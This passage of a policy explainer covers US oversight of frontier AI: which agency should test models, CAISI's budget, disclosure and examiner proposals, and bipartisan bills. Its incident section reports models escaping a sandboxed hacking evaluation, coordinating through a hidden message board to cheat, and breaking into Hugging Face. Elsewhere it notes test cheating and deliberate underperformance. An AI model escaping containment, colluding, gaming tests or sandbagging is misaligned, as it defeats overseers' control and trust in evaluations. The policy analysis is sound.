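A private body would avoid some political pressure but might not be able to stop a release on its own. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a case in which a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed the decision. An AI body might likewise need a government agency to approve any order that kept a company's main product off the market. That agency's leaders would answer to the president, so political pressure could return when they decided whether to block a release. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, also draws on finance to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow part but cannot replace public oversight.

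Courts can correct some abuses, but often slowly. In June the controls on Anthropic's models ended a week after its customer Legion LegalTech sued. A 30-day order could also expire before a judge decided whether it was lawful. Rasser's requirement that the agency publish unclassified findings would help sooner, because other experts could examine the evidence while the order was still in force. A company could also show that officials had treated a competitor with the same problem more leniently.

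## Which agency should do the testing, and what would it cost?

Most of these designs assign the testing to CAISI, but no law sets out the center's duties, so an administration can give them to another agency. The June 2026 executive order already put the NSA in charge of testing models' hacking abilities. Members of Congress have suggested other agencies for the work, including the Energy Department and a newly created one.

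### The candidates

CNAS wants CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks. Egan, Michaels and Withers point out that many agencies have started their own AI projects, all of which need people with deep technical knowledge of AI. A central office could supply that knowledge, while the other agencies contributed theirs on weapons, aircraft or medicines. According to Transformer, CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's model alignment work.

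Companies also trust CAISI enough to show it unreleased models. This may be partly because CAISI has no legal power, so developers risk less by revealing faults to it. That lack of power is also its main weakness. A second weakness is that CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with finding fault in American products.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants the NSA to lead national-security evaluations "in voluntary partnerships with frontier vendors," according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The NSA has skilled hackers and classified intelligence, but it works in secret and may want to keep some software flaws unpatched. It specializes in communications and code-breaking, so another agency would have to test for biological and chemical dangers.

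A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would put the testing program in the Energy Department and require developers to take part. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have supercomputers, classified facilities and weapons scientists. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested in July 2025 that government experts could build tests there. But Transformer notes that the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be testing its own business partners. The bill's most important provision, mandatory participation, would work equally well at another agency.

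Rasser prefers a new agency, which could have legal powers that would be out of place in a standards institute like NIST. A House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, orders a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into a standalone agency within it. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have also considered the departments of Energy, War and State. A new agency would take time to build, and it would still have to borrow classified facilities and weapons experts from other agencies.

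The White House has been taking a larger part in running CAISI. Reuters relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the center, and that the three officials due to move to the White House would report to them. The Associated Press reported that critics worry the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

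It would probably be best to divide the work. CAISI would run the general tests and combine the results, the Energy Department's laboratories would test for nuclear and other weapons knowledge, and the NSA would handle encryption and secret software flaws. CNAS proposes something similar, in which CAISI would add to other agencies' expertise rather than replace it. Dividing the work would avoid duplicating facilities, but only if the other agencies accepted CAISI's lead.

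### Why published figures for CAISI's budget differ

Articles put CAISI's annual budget at $6 million, $10 million, $15 million or $20 million. Most of these figures are defensible, but they measure different things.

Congress provided up to $10 million for 2024, but CNAS says the center may have received closer to $6 million. Congress kept the same limit for 2025. For 2026, it gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ.

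The center also got $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal computer systems. IFP counts half of this money in 2025 and half in 2026, so it adds $5 million to the 2026 appropriation, for a total of $15 million. Counting the full $10 million in 2026 would bring the total to $20 million.

But agencies usually have to repay this fund within five years. By November 2025, NIST had received almost 60 percent of the money and repaid 20 percent. CNAS could not determine which account the repayments came from. If they came from CAISI's own appropriation, they would reduce its $10 million budget by an average of $2 million a year. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to what the center can count on.

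### How IFP reaches $84 million

In its May 2026 paper, IFP estimated the cost of two versions of CAISI. A "limited" center would cost $26 million a year and could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for weapons knowledge, hacking ability, backdoors and Chinese propaganda. It could not organize hackathons, work with the Pentagon's research agency or help industry plan for AI incidents.

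An "equipped" center, able to do everything the AI Action Plan asks, would cost $84 million. IFP divides the center's work into four workstreams, which together cost $52 million. Support staff, overhead, contracts and computing make up most of the remaining $32 million.

| Part of the budget | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Develop tests and standards | 24.6 |
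| Monitor AI and run the tests | 13.7 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | 10.2 |
| **Four workstreams** | **52.0** |
| Support staff, one for every six other employees | 8.7 |
| Other overhead, 10% of staff costs | 6.1 |
| Contracts and grants, 10% of staff costs and overhead | 6.7 |
| Computing, 8% of staff costs and overhead | 5.3 |
| **Total from these shares** | **about 79** |
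| Difference from IFP's total | about 5 |

IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, which gives about $350,000 per employee. If the $52 million for the four workstreams is spent only on staff, it pays for about 150 people.

IFP says that similar organizations have one support employee for every six to ten technical ones. The table uses one for every six, but with one for every ten, the total would be about $74 million. The shares IFP describes therefore leave $5 million to $10 million of its estimate unexplained, although IFP says "up to" $84 million. The center would need roughly one support employee for every four others to reach the full amount.

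The estimate could be too high. The multiplier of 1.8 already includes overhead, so adding another 10 percent may count some costs twice. IFP also uses the same salary for everyone, which it admits is too high for administrative jobs and too low for senior researchers.

Not all of the $84 million would go to testing. Congress could fund most of the testing for about $58 million, the cost of the two workstreams that develop and run tests, assuming the same shares for support, contracts and computing. Even that amount includes some work on standards and foreign AI.

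### Other estimates

CNAS had estimated a lower cost, $59.2 million a year, in November 2025. Its budget covers 100 employees at $342,000 each, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. IFP's cost per employee is almost the same, but its total is higher because it includes more people. CNAS's plan relies more on outsiders, with about a third of the budget going to contracts and similar expenses.

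CNAS's staffing plan includes ten biologists, ten cyber experts and ten people to look for Chinese Communist Party influence in models. The last group seems too large. Propaganda in a chatbot is much less dangerous than help starting a pandemic, and testers can check for propaganda without a laboratory or a security clearance.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* makes the largest proposal, a center called "CAISI+." The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published a summary under the same title. CAISI+ would test models, research how to control them, and warn the president about emergencies. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The White House would study whether CAISI+ needed new powers, such as the power to subpoena companies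 or require access to their models.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a broad AI bill that would authorize $100 million for CAISI. Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June, would authorize only $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer reports that the sum also stayed low because a House rule kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling.

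Even if the bill became law, it would only authorize the funding. Congress would have to pass a separate appropriation before CAISI could spend it.

| Figure | Millions of dollars a year | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | Up to 10 | Money Congress provided |
| IFP's figure for 2026 | 15 | Appropriation plus half of the modernization money |
| House Science Committee bill | 20 | Authorization |
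| IFP, limited center | 26 | Estimate |
| President's 2027 request | 27 | Request to Congress |
| CNAS | 59.2 | Estimate |
| CAISI+ | 67–155 | Estimate, without setup costs |
| IFP, equipped center | 84 | Estimate |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 100 | Authorization |

### The comparison with Britain

Advocates often point out that Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money than CAISI. CNAS puts the British institute's 2026 budget at $88 million. That is almost six times CAISI's budget if CAISI has $15 million, as Transformer reports, and almost nine times if it has $10 million. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The British institute also has more than three times as many employees, according to Transformer.

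The European Union's AI Office started with about $54 million and had more than 100 experts by late 2025. It also enforces European AI law, so it needs staff for work that CAISI does not do.

IFP calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does. This comparison is misleading because the number of frontier models to test does not grow with the size of the government. CAISI would not need nearly ten times the British institute's budget to test them.

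The British institute's budget is a more useful guide to what a capable institute costs. It is very close to IFP's $84 million estimate, but does not independently confirm it, because IFP checked its assumptions against the British institute's staffing. The institute's achievements on that budget, including finding many vulnerabilities in American models, are better evidence.

### What Congress might provide for 2027

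The president's 2027 budget request included $27 million for CAISI, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster tests of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. This would pay for IFP's limited center. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Mythos and GPT-5.5 showed how quickly hacking abilities were improving.

However, the president also wanted to cut NIST's overall research budget. The House bill would provide $725 million for that research, $119 million less than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) shows that the president had requested only $4 million more than the bill would provide. NIST might therefore have to expand CAISI while shrinking its other laboratories.

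The Senate Appropriations Committee did not publish its draft until November 12 (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). A temporary spending law was due to expire on December 11, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the 2027 amounts as still unsettled. If Congress extended the 2026 appropriation, CAISI would get up to $10 million. It could still have less to spend than in 2026 because, by IFP's calculation, the modernization money ends that year.

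If Congress provides too little money, the administration could move funds within NIST. IFP says about 70 percent of NIST's $1.1 billion research account is flexible. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take $69 million, or about 9 percent of that flexible money. Other agencies could also pay CAISI for tests or lend it employees. IFP would also let a new foundation collect donations from companies and charities, but money from AI developers would create the conflict of interest that critics of industry funding fear.

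### Would more money be enough?

With more money, CAISI could run better tests. Two biology trials a year like Active Site's, at $1.9 million each, would use 38 percent of a $10 million budget but less than 5 percent of an $84 million one.

Hiring good testers is harder, because federal pay limits apply no matter how much Congress gives the center. CNAS found that the best-paid job in NIST's 2025 budget for AI evaluation paid $164,000 a year, while OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work. Paying 150 people $285,000 each, the middle of OpenAI's range, would raise the cost of IFP's four workstreams from $52 million to about $76 million. NIST can already exceed the ordinary limit for some senior scientists, and CAISI+ would use special hiring rules and retention bonuses. But Obernolte's bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Obernolte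 proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment too.

CAISI also has trouble keeping its leaders. Chris Fall, who became director after Collin Burns's removal in the spring of 2026, resigned within months. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had also lost other staff and the head of NIST was serving as its acting director. A researcher deciding whether to leave a well-paid job may worry about this instability as much as the salary. A law establishing the center could help, although it would not stop an administration from replacing the director.

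Some tests would also need secure facilities, because they require the model's parameters, which a foreign government might try to steal, or use nuclear secrets. For these, CAISI+ would have a computing center with no connection to outside networks, designed to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. The Federation's memo says neither existing data centers nor AI companies' own computers are secure enough. IAPS adds that the Commerce Department cannot originate some top-secret computing work, so CAISI would need access to classified rooms and computers at the departments of Energy and Defense.

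The computing need not be expensive. The memo cites an estimate that a testing center would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. At $2 an hour per chip, the $5 million that CNAS budgets for computing would rent about 285 chips all year. That would be enough for many ordinary tests, but rented commercial chips would not protect a stolen model's most dangerous secrets. Building a secure site takes years, so the memo recommended starting immediately, with a target of full capacity by early 2027. Using the Energy Department's facilities in the meantime is the most practical part of the plan.

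Even a well-funded, well-staffed CAISI might have little influence, because nobody has to act on its findings. The CAISI+ proposal would make the CAISI director, by law, the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could contribute to the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior national-security officials. These powers would be unusual for the head of a small office inside NIST. They would get urgent findings to the president quickly, though the president could still ignore them.

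## Does testing before release reach dangers that arise inside the companies?

Most early proposals focused on outsiders misusing a released model, so they called for testing just before release. But a model can lead to harm before then. A foreign government might steal it, the company might use it to build other models and miss its mistakes, or the model might do something harmful that nobody told it to do.

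Suppose a company starts using a new model internally on March 1 and plans to release it on April 30. If the government gets the model 30 days before release, the company's staff will have used it for a month before testing starts and for two months by the time it ends. A two-month gap is realistic. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS write that in early 2026 companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. If a company never releases a model, a test tied to release never happens.

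### The July 2026 incident

The model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype "not intended for release," according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had made them less likely to refuse and placed them in an environment with no internet access. Instead of solving the test, the models escaped through the company's internal network and broke into Hugging Face, having worked out that the answers were stored there.

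OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). Some 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used a similar board to try to cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). The agents also got into customer accounts at two other services. OpenAI later acknowledged that earlier signals could have prevented the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

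A day before OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in, it said it had paused another unreleased model that got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

The incident is awkward for advocates of testing because it happened during a capability evaluation with reduced safeguards, the kind of test CAISI prefers. Britain's AI Security Institute has also reported unauthorized behavior by a model during its cyber tests. If governments test more models, they will need better ways to contain them.

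It also shows that testers need to know what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. They could not have learned from a high hacking score that the model would attack another company to cheat. Cheating on tests is common. CNAS cites a finding by METR that on its hardest tasks, at least one in six of frontier models' apparent successes involved cheating. Some models also deliberately do worse when they realize they are being tested, so a low score may understate what a model can do.

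### CNAS's response

Scanlon and Egan published *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* six days after OpenAI's disclosure. They recommend that the White House extend the June executive order's testing framework to powerful models that companies use internally. This would address the gap most directly, but the framework is voluntary and its 30-day period counts back from a release. For internal models, officials would need another date to count from, such as the day employees begin using the model for their work, and the article does not propose one.

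Their second recommendation is mandatory incident reporting that covers internal models. The IFP report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether they involved internal use.

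A reporting deadline would not help if the company failed to recognize the incident, as OpenAI's response to the June alarm suggests. Scanlon and Egan partly anticipate this problem. They also want companies to tell the government about their monitoring and security practices, so that officials can judge whether a company would notice an incident.

CNAS also wants more work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could assure companies that working together on alignment would not break antitrust law. Congress could expand the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI risks. The last recommendation is a larger budget for CAISI, which would help the center study incidents but would not have given it a way to learn about OpenAI's warnings in May and June.

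### What IFP wants the government to watch

IFP's report, published on August 6, is about companies using AI to do AI research. The evidence that this is happening has grown stronger. In one experiment that Fist and colleagues describe, Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with similar time improved it by 23 percent. The research organization GovAI writes in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that in August 2026 Anthropic's AI systems did 26 percent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. These are Anthropic's own figures, and what counts as "high-level" supervision is a matter of judgment.

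Fist and colleagues think automation could be dangerous in two ways. Models might improve so quickly that defenders would have little time to prepare for each new ability. People might also supervise the research less, which could let a model with a hidden fault help design its successor. Neither has caused a disaster, and in August it was still uncertain whether automation was speeding up progress. IFP therefore looks for measures that would be worth taking even if the danger turned out to be small.

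The information it wants is different from a test score. It includes:

- how much more capable a company's internal models are than its public ones
- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with those people designed
- which tasks the company hands over to AI, and how often a person reviews the work
- what incidents have resulted from automated research.

A test of a finished product shows how one model performs on a fixed set of tasks. IFP's measures would show how a company works and how that changes from month to month. A company's public model could pass every test while an internal model rewrote the company's training software with nobody checking, and testers with access to only the public model could not discover this.

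IFP proposes that CAISI place some of its staff inside the companies to follow their main research projects, internal use of models and risk management. CAISI would also write guidelines on how much risk is too much. One example of a threshold is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. Developers have already told the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved. If a model crossed a threshold, officials would consider encouraging the company to move staff and computing power from automated research to safety work or new products. IFP does not think automated research justifies this step yet.

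The report proposes that companies publish most of the research data voluntarily, and that the law require disclosure only about risk management, incidents and the documents that set out how a model should behave. IFP argues that commercial secrecy is manageable because leading developers probably know most of the industry-wide figures already. That may be true, but a company has less reason to volunteer figures showing that its own supervision is poor, which are the figures the government most needs.

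### A duty to disclose

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a framework that would require companies to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on it in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The group's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), explains how such a requirement could work.

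It borrows from the rules for publicly traded companies. Developers would file a confidential report every quarter on how far they had automated their research, and a notice within four business days of discovering a major change. The short deadline is important because quarterly figures can quickly become outdated. If Anthropic's share of lightly supervised work grew at a steady rate between March and August, it nearly doubled every month. A quarterly figure could then be too low by a factor of seven by the time the next one was due.

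The reports would give figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person reviews. To see why the review rate matters, suppose that AI agents make 10,000 changes to a company's software and five of them are harmful. If staff check a random 1 percent of the changes, the chance that they look at even one harmful change is

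1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5 percent.

If reviewers check 20 percent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, but they would still have to recognize the problem. The blueprint therefore also covers whether reviewers have enough time and information, and whether they can step in before the company uses the work.

To protect trade secrets, the government would exempt the filings from freedom-of-information requests and publish summaries of only the section on safety and oversight. It could penalize a company for a knowingly false disclosure, but not merely for a truthful one. These protections would make companies more willing to be honest, but outsiders would have to rely on the government to notice problems and act on them. Officials have kept even the rules of the current testing framework private.

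Besides disclosure, the blueprint calls for a team of government examiners to supervise each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or internal use as well as its release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The blueprint goes well beyond what the group emphasized in May, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) suggested making federal contracts depend on a test and a "greenlight" before release.

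### What each measure would cost

These proposals and Alstott's 2023 call for tests during training would give the government four main ways to see what happens inside a company, each revealing something different.

| Measure | Danger it could catch | What the company would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during training | A dangerous ability, before staff start using the model | Unfinished models, including some it will never sell |
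| Government staff in the company | Careless internal use and ignored warnings | Research plans and daily work |
| Reports on internal use | Falling human supervision, and incidents the company has noticed | Figures on computing power, staffing and automation |
| Security standards | Theft of the model | Details of its networks and buildings |

Tests during training can be expensive if the company has to wait for the results. If a training run costs $140 million in chip rental and lasts 90 days, each day costs about $1.6 million, so a ten-day pause would waste about $16 million. The company could avoid this by giving testers a saved copy and continuing to train, but the copy would be ten days out of date by the time the results arrived. A partly trained model can also be a poor guide to the finished one, because developers add many skills near the end.

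Placing officials in companies would be the most intrusive measure, but it might have been the most useful at OpenAI. An official who heard about the message board in May could have asked why the test was still running. The staff in IFP's plan would mainly observe and advise, while the examiners in the Americans for Responsible Innovation plan would judge whether a company was following the rules. Employees would probably speak more freely to an adviser than to an examiner, but an adviser would have less power to make the company stop. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would also put government evaluators in the companies.

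Resident examiners would also see the plans of several competitors and might later take jobs with one of them. The blueprint proposes rotating the examiners and restricting such moves. IFP earlier estimated a cost of about $350,000 per employee. At that rate, placing six people at each of five developers would cost $10.5 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's entire 2026 appropriation.

A capability test shows how much damage a stolen model could do, but not whether the company's security would prevent the theft. A thief wants the weights, which make up most of a model's parameters. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, as with an open-weight model. Fist and colleagues write that well-resourced foreign governments can already steal weights and that companies cannot reliably stop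 them.

IFP wants CAISI and the NSA to write guidelines for reaching the top two levels of RAND's five-level security scale. It also wants the government to build a secure data center where companies could move an especially dangerous model. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small demonstration site and $277 million to $345 million for a full-scale one. The full-scale site would cost three to four times IFP's proposed annual budget for CAISI.

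Security standards would expose fewer trade secrets than the other measures, because inspectors could check locks, networks and access lists without learning how the company trains its models. Strict controls would still slow researchers down. Testing can also weaken security if a company has to send unreleased models to a government computer, since this gives thieves a second target. A secure government site would reduce that risk and make it harder for a model to escape during a test.

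### Is this still narrow and light?

Advocates have presented testing as narrow because it covers a few companies and a few dangers, and as light because it ends after a short review. Testing would still cover only a few companies if it were extended to dangers that arise inside them. The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint covers only developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

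The other limits are harder to keep. The blueprint adds automated research, manipulation and loss of control to the familiar list of weapons and cyberattacks. Internal use has no release date, so a review has no obvious end date. Government staff would have to keep watching for as long as the company kept developing models.

Supporters of extending testing to models used inside companies think it is unavoidable. CNAS points out that the government has no oversight of what these models can do, and that companies are under less pressure to disclose an incident that harms nobody outside. The government already inspects private laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, whether or not they sell a product. The comparison is reasonable for a model that can break into other companies' computers, but less so for ordinary experiments on models that pose no special danger.

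Opponents can reply that supervising a company's research gives the government much more power than testing its product. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, had already called the White House's unpublished framework a "de facto licensing regime" (Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026)). He was not discussing internal models, but his complaint would be stronger if officials could also halt a company's experiments. IFP shares some of this worry and warns against creating a new regulatory apparatus that somebody could misuse.

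The White House accord relies on private audits instead. This avoids giving officials daily access to research, but an annual audit could easily miss a problem that develops over a few weeks.

The case for extension also relies on a narrower part of the original argument, that companies have weak incentives to act on a warning or disclose an incident. The government's secret knowledge of weapons is of little help in judging whether a company supervises its AI agents properly. The OpenAI case is good evidence that a company may ignore a warning, but it supports incident reports and outside checks on monitoring more clearly than it supports a power to stop research.

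Those two measures, along with security standards, could remain fairly light, unlike permanent examiners with the power to halt development. Such examiners might still be justified if companies hand most of their research over to AI, but supporters would have to defend the policy as general supervision of AI companies instead of a short test before release.

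## Why did the case appeal to members of both parties, and who rejected it?

Senators from both parties proposed federal review of frontier models well before the events of 2026. In December 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and three colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to check that developers had protected their most advanced models against misuse for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later. Two years later, members of Congress had proposed measures ranging from a larger CAISI to a licensing system.

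### The bills

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the Energy Department 90 days after enactment to start testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Some of the tests would be classified, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The testing would cover "adverse AI incidents," which include foreign adversaries using a model as a weapon, models scheming or escaping control, and serious harm to civil liberties or competition. Ninety days is enough time to assemble some benchmarks, but probably not to prepare and run a biology trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks for the laboratory work alone. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender,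 2026).

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have established CAISI in law and had it write voluntary security standards, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the CAISI provisions to an older bipartisan bill that would have had the center's director oversee evaluations of American and foreign AI systems. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

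Seven weeks later, the two sponsors turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in all. It relies on private inspectors instead of CAISI. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization," a private firm licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. The firm would continually assess whether, with the developer's safeguards in place, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That assessment requires more than a capability test, because somebody also has to decide how much the benefits are worth.

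The July bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The June draft had no single-incident condition, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. Under the July bill, ten related cyberattacks that each caused $200 million in damage might not count. But the July bill was stricter about which incidents must be reported. The forum had noted that the draft's definition left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls, and the July bill included some of those cases.

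A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have three days to tell the commerce secretary, who could restrict the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. This is similar to Rasser's emergency remedy, but the restrictions could last much longer before anyone had to renew them.

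These orders would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Anthropic's models for that reason, though it might still have given another, such as keeping the models away from foreign intelligence services.

In November Trahan released a revised version of the bill that would let states pass stronger laws. It also added a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that build their own successors, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, but Trahan has said they are still talking.

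Two stronger proposals followed within weeks. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this "a full-on licensing regime" in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

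| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would examine the models | Power over release | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department | Developers must take part in testing | Not law |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | CAISI and private verifiers | Mainly a framework of standards, audits and reports | Draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
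| FRONTIER Act, July | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Private verifiers | Commerce secretary, by temporary order | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Private verifiers | Government can block dangerous models | Revised text released |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Private verifiers | Approval needed before release | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators | Commerce secretary can block release | Discussion draft |

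The June draft's provisions on CAISI are close to what CNAS and IFP asked for. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill goes further by making testing mandatory immediately, while the 2025 CNAS report recommends only preparing a mandate. The FRONTIER Act gives private firms much of the work that the think tanks wanted the government to do. Schiff's bill is closest to Alstott's 2023 proposal, in which the government could hold back an unsafe model.

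The draft SAFE AI Act goes further than any of the main think-tank designs. Like IFP's proposal, it would put government staff inside the companies, but IFP wanted them mainly to observe and advise. The Act would also let CAISI require a company to limit how quickly its models' capabilities grow and to keep people supervising the work. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Apart from the commerce secretary's emergency powers, most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

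None of these proposals has become law. Eleven other AI bills, or parts of them, cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House sent the July FRONTIER Act to two committees (Policy Soup, *H.R. 9925 (119th)*). In the Senate, negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A reported bill from Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar still looked far from a deal in October (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

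Bills that don't pass by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only a month before that, so it is probably more useful as a starting point for the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

### Why sponsors from both parties signed on

Both parties already expect the federal government to keep biological weapons away from terrorists and to defend the country against foreign hackers, so a legislator can support testing for those dangers without giving Washington an entirely new duty. The best evidence for this explanation is that the Trump administration kept CAISI's work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons when Lutnick took "safety" out of the center's name in 2025.

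However, this explanation fits the early proposals better than the recent ones, because members of both parties now want a law on keeping control of a company's software, which is not a traditional federal duty. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). Hashim and Irwin report that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also said he supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue."

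The case also avoids most disputes over bias and speech. A Republican who suspects that "AI safety" means censoring conservatives can still support testing whether a model helps make a virus. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, cyberattacks, violent or criminal conduct by models, and loss of control, but not offensive or false speech. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is a partial exception because it covers harm to civil liberties. Members of both parties may have agreed on that phrase easily because they can each interpret it to cover their own concerns.

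CNAS and IFP both include testing for Chinese propaganda in their plans for CAISI. Although this testing concerns speech, politicians who disagree about speech in the United States can still support checking models for a foreign government's censorship.

Competition with China gives members of both parties another reason to support testing. The Romney–Reed bill has "American dominance" in its title, and several FRONTIER Act sponsors used similar language when they introduced it. Obernolte said the act would help the United States remain "the global leader in AI." Trahan promised to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive." Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries." The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen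 Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes all three.

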